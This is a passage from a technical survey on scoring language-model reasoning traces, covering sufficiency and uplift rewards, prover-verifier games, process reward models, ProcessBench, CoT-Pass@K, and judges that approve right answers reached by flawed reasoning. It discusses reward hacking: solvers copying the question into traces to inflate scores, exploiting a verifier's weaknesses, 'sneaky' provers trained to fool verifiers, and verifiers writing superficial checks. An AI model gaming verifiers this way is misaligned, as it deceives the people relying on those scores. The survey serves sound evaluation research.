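Final accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent without expert traces to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets of traces. Some of the rise in SR is unsurprising, because o3-mini was prompted to write traces from which a verifier could deduce the same answer. The rise in CIR is harder to explain as imitation of a style, because CIR depends on the solver's own probabilities.

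Yu and colleagues also tried using SR as a reward, which needs no expert traces. They rewarded each attempt with its ordinary score for the answer plus its SR of 0 or 1. SR rose, CIR generally rose with it, and accuracy stayed about the same. Using CIR as the extra reward had similar effects.

A model could cheat by copying the question into the trace, so that the reader has it in both runs. The trace about 91*a* + 101 = 2103 does this in its first sentence, and a reader could solve the equation from there without the later steps. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the trained models with a stricter version, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question. The gains remained, so copying the question can't account for all of them.

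Neither version requires the steps to be true, and some of the traces from the SR-trained model are concrete but wrong. In an exercise on hexadecimal numbers, the model computes a shift, a product and a sum. It gets the shift wrong, and its final answer, −0xa, does not follow from the sum. GPT-4o mini also supplied both the reward and the main evaluation, so the evaluation may not reveal whether the model learned to exploit that verifier's weaknesses.

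### Uplift and the no-trace baseline

SR withholds the question in one run to find out how much the trace contributes. Another way is to keep the question and withhold the trace. The reader's accuracy with the trace minus its accuracy without it is called uplift.

Unless evaluators measure the reader's accuracy without the trace, they can credit the trace for what the reader already knew. Cheng and colleagues tested several readers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that draws heavily on academic knowledge. The readers differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same until near the end of it. In 64.4 percent of cases, a reader's first correct answer came before the trace had stated the answer. The trace may have helped in some of those cases, but a correct answer alone can't show that it did.

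Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use uplift to train solvers, in a method called TraceLift. The solver writes only a trace. A reader with fixed weights, from the same model family, receives the problem and the trace and writes the final program or answer, which a program then checks. During training the reader makes *K* attempts with the trace and *K* without it:

uplift = (successes with the trace − successes without it) / K

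Han and colleagues mostly use *K* = 3. Their reward for a trace is

reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Success is 1 if the reader's output passes and 0 if it fails. Quality is scored from 0 to 1 by a separate model trained on 6,000 problems, each with a sound trace and several copies of that trace containing injected errors. This model never receives the reader's output or its pass/fail result.

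TraceLift multiplies quality by usefulness because a coherent trace may leave out a detail that the reader needs, and a flawed trace may happen to help. One programming task is to count the vowels in a word, including *y* only when it is the last letter. After training on success alone, the solver wrote a plan that included *y* among the ordinary vowels and added a separate rule for a final *y*, which would count a final *y* twice. The TraceLift solver kept the rule for ordinary vowels separate from the rule for a final *y*.

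There is also a mathematical reason. The training method compares traces written for the same problem, and all of them share one no-trace baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. On average, then, uplift alone would rank the traces exactly as success does. Han and colleagues show this in their own analysis, where the expected reward comes to

0.5 × baseline + 0.5 × (1 + quality) × uplift

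Suppose the reader succeeds a third of the time without a trace and every time with one, so the uplift is 2/3. A trace with a quality score of 0.9 then gets 0.8 on average, and one with a score of 0.3 gets 0.6. If the reader always succeeds with or without a trace, the uplift is 0 and both traces get 0.5. If a trace lowers the reader's success rate, a higher quality score makes the penalty larger, which seems right for a persuasive trace that misleads. But a trace with a quality score of 0 still gets half as much credit for its uplift as a perfect one, so a flawed trace can beat a sound one if it helps the reader enough.

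The table shows the percentage of problems that each solver-reader pair got right across four code benchmarks and four mathematics benchmarks. "Success only" means that the training reward depended only on whether the reader's output passed.

| Model family | Code: untrained | Code: success only | Code: TraceLift | Maths: untrained | Maths: success only | Maths: TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
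| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

TraceLift is ahead in every comparison, but most of the margins are small. The largest, 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, comes from training a small set of added weights. It shrank to 1.8 points when Han and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead. On code, raising *K* from 3 to 5 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54.9 to 53.2, even though it should make the estimate of uplift more accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more attempts blurs useful differences between traces, but ordinary variation between training runs could also produce a drop of that size.

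Removing parts of the reward gives better evidence for the combination. When quality was added to the reward directly instead of being multiplied by uplift, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.6 on code, slightly below its score when trained on success alone. The score was about the same when an ordinary language-model judge replaced the trained quality model. That judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 traces, so in practice the reward was success plus uplift, and uplift should on average add nothing to success alone.

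The gains seem to extend beyond this one reader. When Qwen2.5-7B solved the mathematics problems by itself, it scored 70.2 percent after TraceLift and 65.6 percent after training on success alone.

### What a strong reader hides

The idea that a less capable model should be able to follow a solution comes from prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned these games into a training method for language models. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems and earns a reward for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions of both kinds.

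Ideally, the game ends with two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. In practice, the goal is an approximate version of each.

The game helped both human judges and the small verifier. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When training rewarded only correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on. With the game, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds when judging the helpful prover. However, the prover was less accurate than when it was trained on correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

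The verifier in this game scores solutions rather than using them to reach an answer. Yu and colleagues say this work inspired SR, which keeps the aim of making a trace usable by another model but has no sneaky prover. The lack of a sneaky prover helps explain why a convincing falsehood can score 1.

The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When it was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

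A strong reader causes a different problem, because it can supply what the trace leaves out. Suppose the trace for Beth's cookies says only "4 × 2 = 8 dozen, shared among 16 people". A strong reader converts the 8 dozen into 96 cookies and returns 6, while a weak one might divide 8 by 16. SR would be 1 with the strong reader, even though the trace omits the conversion from dozens to cookies.

Yu and colleagues chose a strong reader so that it could make use of sophisticated reasoning. This strengthens the evidence from a low score, since even a capable model failed to get the answer from the trace, but it weakens the evidence from a high one. They repeated the evaluation with GPT-4.1 mini as the reader, and the changes in SR over training were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). They conclude that SR doesn't depend on which strong reader is used. But both models come from OpenAI and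 are much more capable than a solver with 3 billion parameters, so the test can't reveal gaps in the trace that both of them fill.

Even small readers fill gaps in a trace when they can reason before answering. Cheng and colleagues reran their AIME experiment, this time letting readers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters continue the reasoning first. In this version, 88 percent of the first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. The researchers then looked at 494 partial traces that had enabled a reader to solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. Nearly half contained only an approach, such as a useful equation or a way of splitting the problem into cases, and the reader did the rest. These traces would reasonably get credit under an uplift measure, but the measure wouldn't show that the reader did most of the work.

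Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared weak and strong readers. They gave readers growing portions of correct traces from 12 solvers, let the readers continue from each portion, and averaged their accuracy across portions. They used only problems that every solver had answered correctly, so that differences in scores would come from the traces. With two weak readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the traces of the most accurate solver, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12. Longer traces tended to score higher, but the ranking stayed broadly similar after adjusting for length.

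On a subset of 151 mathematics problems, the researchers repeated the test with stronger readers:

| Reader | Lowest solver score | Highest solver score | Rank correlation with Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.49 | 0.75 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Every solver scores well when Qwen3-4B is the reader, and the gap between the best and the worst is much smaller, but their order changes only moderately. A strong reader can therefore help to rank solvers, but its high scores are weak evidence that their traces are complete. A reader's size is a poor guide to how much it can make up for gaps in a trace. Qwen3-4B is far smaller than Llama-3.3-70B, but it solved more of these problems without any trace.

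A weak reader has the opposite fault. It may fail because it lacks knowledge that no reasonable trace would spell out. Roytburg and colleagues found a sign of this when they used Phi-3-Mini as a judge. On mathematics, the easier a solver's traces were for weak readers to follow, the better the judge caught errors injected into them (a rank correlation of 0.85). On graduate-level science questions this relationship disappeared, and the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.57, close to guessing. Their explanation is that checking such traces takes facts that a model this small doesn't have and can't work out from the trace.

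## Scoring each step, or the whole chain, with a verdict

A reader's success shows that a trace was useful, but the trace can still contain false statements. In step-level scoring, a verifier looks for these directly by labeling each step, and a rule combines the labels into one score.

### Cutting the trace and labelling the steps

Splitting a trace at blank lines is the simplest way to divide it, but solvers use blank lines very differently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that some solutions had breaks between fragments too short to be complete steps, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, insert new ones so that each paragraph was a complete step. The model also altered the content of fewer than 0.5 percent of the solutions, so the researchers discarded any whose final answer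 changed.

A prompted judge can then receive the problem, the numbered steps and the proposed answer, and return a short comment and a label for each step. In one such format, +1 means that the step is correct and advances the solution, and 0 means that it is correct but trivial. A label of −1 means that the step is wrong, can't be verified or depends on an earlier wrong step. A last line labels the final answer in the same way. For a flawed solution to the problem about Beth's cookies, the output might be:

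| Step | Text | Label | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beth shares the cookies equally among 16 people. | 0 | restates the problem |
| 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | +1 | correct |
| 3 | A dozen is 10, so 8 × 10 = 80 cookies | −1 | a dozen is 12 |
| 4 | 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | −1 | depends on step 3 |
| Answer | 5 | −1 | wrong |

Step 4 divides correctly, so a judge with different instructions might reasonably give it +1. Zheng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking the judge only to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there isn't one.

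Where the trace is cut into steps also affects any score that averages over them. If a correct step counts as 1, a neutral step as 0.5 and a wrong step as 0, this trace scores 1.5/4 = 0.375. Merging steps 3 and 4 into one paragraph raises the score to 1.5/3 = 0.5, although the reasoning is the same.

### Combining the labels

Multiplying these labels gives a meaningless score. The neutral first step makes the product 0, and without that step the two wrong steps would cancel out to give +1. The minimum works better because it is −1 if any step is wrong, but it ranks a flawless trace that restates the problem below one that doesn't.

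It makes sense to multiply the probabilities from a process reward model. The table compares several rules for combining them on two invented traces, one with a single doubtful step and one that is long but has no obvious weak point.

| | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step probabilities | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.90 for each of 12 steps |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.28 |
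| First step below 0.5 | step 3 | none |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The product, which Lightman and colleagues used, is almost equal for the two traces because every extra step lowers it. The minimum separates them clearly, but it would be the same for a trace with five steps at 0.30 as for a trace with one. Only the first-error rule locates the problem, but it needs a threshold, and at 0.92 the long trace would fail at its first step.

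The product and the first error are closely related. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define the probability of each possible location in terms of the step probabilities *r*:

P(first error at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

P(no error) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

where *T* is the number of steps. For the short trace, the probability is 0.63 for a first error at step 3 and 0.26 for no error. For the long trace, the probability of no error is only 0.28, but the most likely location, step 1, has a probability of just 0.10. "No error" is therefore still the best single guess, even though the product looks poor.

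The minimum, the product and the first error all treat a mistake as permanent. This is harsh on solvers that explore and correct themselves, as some did in Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a sound argument, and that it repairs a broken one. If *p* is the probability that the argument is sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

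p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the next step has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0. Then *p* falls to 0.095. If the step after that has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0, *p* recovers to 0.91. Gan and colleagues use the value after the last step as the score for the whole solution, so this solution scores 0.91, whereas the minimum would be 0.095. The last value is better for judging whether the finished argument holds, and the minimum is better for detecting whether the solver made a mistake along the way.

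In practice the choice can matter less than the invented traces suggest. When Gadetsky and colleagues used their scorer to select one of several solutions, the last step's score did only marginally better than the product. When Gan and colleagues tested their scorer without the repair probability, accuracy fell by 3.3 points when they used it to choose which partial solutions to continue in a search, but by only 1.3 points on ProcessBench. The smaller loss makes sense because ProcessBench tests only whether a scorer finds the first error, so later steps don't count.

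### Where the labels come from

Human annotators give the most direct labels, but the work is slow and experts disagree. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave them reference solutions. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution they checked, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8 percent of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

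Gan and colleagues point out a different limitation in PRM800K, the 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The annotators stopped at the first error, so the labels give a scorer few examples of successful repairs to learn from.

A stronger model can label steps more cheaply and in more subjects, but the scorer may then learn that model's mistakes. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) use a planning program instead of people or a judge model. The program can compute the value of every move in puzzles such as stacking blocks. An impossible move gets 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, and a move on an optimal plan gets 1. This gave them nearly a million labelled steps, but only for problems a planner can represent.

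Gadetsky and colleagues train a scorer without correctness labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a general-purpose model assigns to that sign. The scorer learns to choose the error locations that make the signs most probable across several traces together.

The most widely copied labels come from the Math-Shepherd method, with *K* continuations sampled from each step. There are two versions:

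soft label = (continuations that reach the reference answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model continues eight times from step 3 of the cookie trace, "A dozen is 10, so 8 × 10 = 80 cookies". Two continuations divide 80 by 16 and answer 5. The other six correct the dozen to 12, get 96 cookies and answer 6. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, so the method marks a wrong step as correct. It can also give a correct step early in a hard problem a label of 0, if the model makes a mistake later in all eight continuations.

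*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Using larger models didn't raise the agreement, perhaps because a more capable model is better at recovering from a bad step.

Their remedy is to have a judge read each successful continuation and ignore it if it explicitly corrects the step being labeled. In the cookie example, all six successes would stop counting and the label would drop to 0. With a small judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 67 and 69 percent, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. The filter doesn't help when a correct step's label is too low because of later mistakes, and it might miss a continuation that switched to 12 per dozen without saying so.

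### Testing a step scorer

ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find errors that experts have already located. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the scorer has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer identifies the step with the error, and *b* is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. *b* is the true positive rate, but *a* is stricter than the true negative rate, because a scorer that rejects a flawed solution but picks the wrong step gets no credit.

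The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawless solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. When Zheng and colleagues prompted the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a judge, it passed every flawless GSM8K solution but located the error in only 15.5 percent of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 26.8, while an ordinary average would be 57.8.

Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark from equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Among the solutions with right answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. Labels based on whether continuations reach the right answer are therefore likely to be least reliable on the hardest problems.

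The table gives average F1 scores over the four subsets. The figures for Gadetsky, Xie and Gan and their colleagues are from 2026.

| Scorer | Source of its labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | sampled continuations | 31.5 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | none | 48.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B | people (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B | sampled continuations, corrected | 57.4 |
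| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 61.9 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B | people, plus final answers | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | sampled continuations, double-checked by a judge | 73.5 |
| o1-mini | prompted judge | 87.9 |

Label quality makes a large difference. Xie and colleagues' scorer reached only 30.4 when they trained it on uncorrected labels, and correcting the labels nearly doubled its score. They corrected them partly with the judge's filter and partly by overriding labels that strongly conflicted with the scorer's own predictions.

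The trained scorers in the table are all small, and the best result comes from o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Zheng and colleagues say prompted judges do better because they can reason before giving a verdict. Current frontier models would probably score higher.

Researchers also test scorers by having them pick the best of several solutions and checking whether the chosen solution's final answer is correct, but this is a poor test of how well they find errors. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten scorers choose among eight solutions by the same solver. All ten had an average accuracy between 60.0 and 60.8 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, while perfect choices would have reached 69.1 percent. Math-Shepherd got 60.4 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM got 60.6, even though their ProcessBench scores differ by 42 points.

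PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark for process reward models, is designed to test step-level judgments in finer detail. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) cites PRMBench and ProcessBench as evidence that finding the first error is still difficult.

Chi and Wang tested models on 100 synthetic logic traces of seven to ten steps, in which a program had planted an error and worked out its consequences. The best model, Gemini 3.1, classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but located the first error in only 82.5% of the traces. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of the steps correctly and located the first error in 57.5% of the traces. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is a different skill from classifying steps.

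That explanation isn't needed to account for the numbers. To find an error at step 5, a model has to label five steps in a row correctly. If its mistakes were independent, a model with 0.941 accuracy per step would do this 0.941⁵ = 0.74 of the time, and one with 0.866 would do it 0.49 of the time. Both models did better than that. The gap still matters in practice, because a per-step accuracy of 94 percent overstates how well a model can find where an argument goes wrong.

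### Counting only approved chains

Some evaluators need only a verdict on the whole chain of reasoning, not the location of the error. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, added such verdicts to Pass@K, a common measure of the probability that at least one of *K* attempts at a problem has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K (for "chain of thought"), counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning.

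To estimate both, an evaluator samples *G* solutions to a problem, with *G* at least as large as *K*. Let *C* be the number with a right answer and *D* the number that also have an approved chain. Then

Pass@K = 1 − binom(G − C, K) / binom(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − binom(G − D, K) / binom(G, K)

where binom(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of *K* solutions contains no success. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

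Suppose a solver writes 10 solutions, of which 4 have the right answer and 1 of those 4 also has an approved chain. There are 252 ways to choose 5 solutions from the 10. Only 6 of them include no right answer, so Pass@5, the chance of choosing at least one right answer, is 1 − 6/252 = 0.976. The one approved solution is missing from 126 of them, so CoT-Pass@5, which also requires an approved chain, is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

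Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This training clearly improves a model's first attempt. But Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the base model, without this training, often catches up on Pass@K when both models get enough attempts, and they proposed that the training adds no new reasoning and only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

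Pass@K is a weak basis for that argument when *K* is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time.

Base models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make the squared diagonal 960, but it also misplaced a point and got 480, the reference answer.

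Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge and gave it the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. They prompted it to check for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no. It judged every chain three times, and they reported separate results for chains with at least one yes, at least two, and all three.

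Requiring more yes verdicts approves fewer flawed chains but rejects more sound ones. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a flawed chain 20 percent of the time and is run three times. If its verdicts are independent, all three will be yes for only 0.8 percent of flawed chains, while at least one will be yes for 49 percent. But verdicts from the same model on the same text are unlikely to be independent, so repeating the check does little to catch an error that the model consistently misses.

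On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with and overtook the trained one on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *K* up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or had seen them in training, and that Minerva was too different from the problems used in reinforcement learning.

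They conclude that rewarding right answers also encourages correct reasoning, even though nobody checks the reasoning during training. Their mathematical argument relies on the training method comparing each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. Suppose 20 percent of chains are sound, sound chains reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and unsound ones reach it 30 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. On average, sound chains score 0.48 above this and unsound ones 0.12 below it, so training makes sound chains more common.

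The argument depends on sound chains being more likely than unsound ones to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a model has learned a shortcut that happens to give right answers. The argument also holds only on average, because an unsound chain with a right answer still earns the full reward.

Their training run shows this limit. The share of right answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose from the first steps of training. But on the easier training questions, where nearly all answers were right after 180 steps, the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of the reasoning. The AIME results also fit Yu and colleagues' suggestion that answer rewards improve traces when a model can't learn the task without them.

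How far we can trust the AIME result depends on the judge's mistakes. Wrongly approved chains matter most at large *K*, where one is enough to count a problem as solved. If the judge approves 1 percent of flawed chains and a problem has 100 flawed chains with right answers, it has a 63 percent chance of approving at least one. This error would mainly help the base model, which has more such chains, so it can't easily explain the trained model's lead.

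Wrongly rejected chains could explain part of it. The judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, and the base model's printed solutions are short. If the trained model writes out more of its working, the judge may approve more of its chains even if the reasoning is no better. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, but they mostly checked difficult problems where the base model had reached a right answer through flawed reasoning. Those checks support the judge's rejections of bad chains but provide much less evidence about how often it rejects good ones.

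## Whether judges check the steps or only the answer

CoT-Pass@K counts a right answer only if a judge approves the reasoning, so it adds little unless the judge actually checks the steps. A judge can get most verdicts right without doing so. It can solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the solver's, and approve the trace if the two match. For Beth's cookies, this shortcut correctly approves output A and rejects output D. It fails on output B, which adds 4 batches to 2 dozen and gets 6 by coincidence. (Output C is a poor test, because a judge can reasonably count its copying slip as an error.)

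Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning distinguish a judge that checks the steps from one that checks only the answer. Strong solvers produce few such solutions. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 among 237 physics traces, so a judge that misses all of them can still have a good overall score. Other researchers have created such cases by injecting errors into correct solutions.

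### Right answers with injected flaws

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning. They took solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, made the reasoning invalid in one of four ways while keeping the correct answer, and checked all the results by hand.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | The same flaw in Beth's problem | Items |
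|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | They removed a fact from the question and kept the solution | The question no longer gives the number of people, but the solution still divides by 16 | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | They put the steps in random order | 96 ÷ 16 = 6; 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | They deleted an essential step | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, so each person gets 6 | 228 |
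| Circular reasoning | They had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a solution that assumes its conclusion | Each person gets 6 because 6 is the number that makes the shares equal | 256 |

In two control sets of 861 solutions each, judging by the answer alone gives the correct verdict. One set pairs sound reasoning with right answers, and the other pairs flawed reasoning with wrong answers. The judges were nine reasoning models and 195 people in the United States with at least a secondary education. They graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws, and any lower grade counted as a rejection. They also solved some of the problems themselves.

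| Task | People (%) | Models, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8 | 94.7 or more |
| Accept sound reasoning with a right answer | 83.1 | 90.5–96.6 |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3 | 97.4–99.9 |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer | 74.5 | 25.2–83.4 |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest score in the last row. GPT-5 rejected 51.6 percent of these solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 78.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 did best, rejecting 83.4 percent. People did only 6.3 points worse at this task than at solving the problems.

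The comparison slightly favors people, because their problems all came from the grade-school set, while the models also judged competition problems, on which the models did worse. People also rejected more of the sound solutions than the models did. On solutions with a correct final answer, people's balanced accuracy was about 0.79, compared with at most 0.74 for GPT-5 and at least 0.87 for Fable 5, the best model.

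Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions in the wrong-answer control, so the judges might have rejected them because of their style. Sun and colleagues generated 240 new wrong solutions that copied the style of the originals. Five of the judges still rejected between 88.8 and 99.6 percent of them.

The results also depend heavily on the type of flaw. The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many struggled with shuffled steps. All of them did poorly on missing steps, as did people, who were close to chance. In one item with a missing step, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 40 miles remaining after the first stop, then 25 miles between the stops, without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but called it minor and gave full marks, as many teachers would.

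The instructions cover only some of these cases. They include an example of a shuffled solution graded 1, so a judge that gives such a solution a 3 has not followed them. They have no example of a missing step, only a mention of "logical leaps" in the description of grade 1. In more formal settings, an omission matters more. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a logic problem in which a solver combined two facts but left out the rule that connects them to its conclusion. The language-model judges accepted the step, but a formal verifier rejected it.

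None of the four flaws resembles the one in output B, where the method is wrong. The dataset mostly tests whether judges notice support that is missing or out of order. A judge that is lax about both could still catch a false calculation.

Process reward models, which score every step, had similar trouble. Sun and colleagues rejected a solution if its lowest step score fell below 0.5. With this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8 percent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8 percent of those with right answers. It rejected only 49 percent of the flawed solutions with a missing step. One likely reason is that every remaining step in such a solution is true when read alone. Another is that training labels based on sampled continuations can be too high after a gap, because the model writing the continuations often fills it.

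### Why judges approve these solutions

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to answer confirmation, in which the judge works out the right answer, finds it in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses the flaws. To look for this in the judges' reasoning, they used Claude Haiku 5.5 to classify whether each judge solved the problem first or traced the steps, and whether it missed the flaw, noticed but excused it, or penalised it. On solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning, the judges often solved the problem first, and often missed or excused the flaw. When the answer was wrong, the excuses largely disappeared.

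In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution says that the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20" and cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with reasoning equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, an equation that doesn't appear in the solution. The judge had some basis for this, since the solution does state that 20 and its double add up to 60, but this is a valid check of the answer and not a way to find it.

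The classification is a weak measurement. The researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with Haiku on the judge's approach in 73 of them. A classifier that always answered "tracing the steps" would have agreed in 62. For the closed models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. A judge's written reasoning also may not be what determined its verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that a step-by-step verifier often wrote a superficial check that justified a verdict it was already leaning towards. When it wrongly accepted a step, it repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. Changing the verifier's internal state just before it wrote each check could make it stricter or more lenient.

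Sun and colleagues therefore also examined the internal states of four open-weight judges. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a judge's internal state whether a solution's reasoning was valid. For shuffled solutions, the probe was right much more often than the judge's verdict. GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8 percent of them, but the probe identified 84.0 percent as invalid. The judge had apparently detected that the steps were out of order but approved the solution anyway. That fits answer confirmation, but it also fits a judge that treats the order of the steps as unimportant. For solutions with missing premises, the probe did only about as well as the verdicts, so the judges probably hadn't detected those flaws at all.

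To test whether the right answer causes a judge to accept a solution, the researchers used solutions that the judge had wrongly accepted. They gave the judge each solution again with the answer increased by 1 and recorded its internal representation of the wrong answer. They then inserted this representation while the judge read the original text. The table compares how often this changed the verdict from accept to reject with how often editing the answer in the text did.

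| Judge | Answer edited in the text (%) | Internal representation replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 52.2 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 85.6 |

This shows that the judges' approval depended on the answer being right. It is weaker evidence that a right answer stops them from checking the steps, because the wrong answer gives them a new and legitimate reason to reject. In one case, GPT-oss-20B had accepted an empty derivation of an expression that begins 21*a*⁵. After the change, it rejected the solution because the first term was now 22*a*⁵, but still did not object to the derivation. The judges did worse when their verdicts did not change, since they accepted both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

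Sun and colleagues suspect that training that rewards right answers causes the problem, but they did not test this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 scored better, which suggests that training can also reduce the problem. Sun and colleagues mention that some developers may already have found a way to do this.

### An audit of CoT-Pass@K

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge inside the metric. They took 720 correct solutions that two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrote for five sets of mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four altered copies of each solution:

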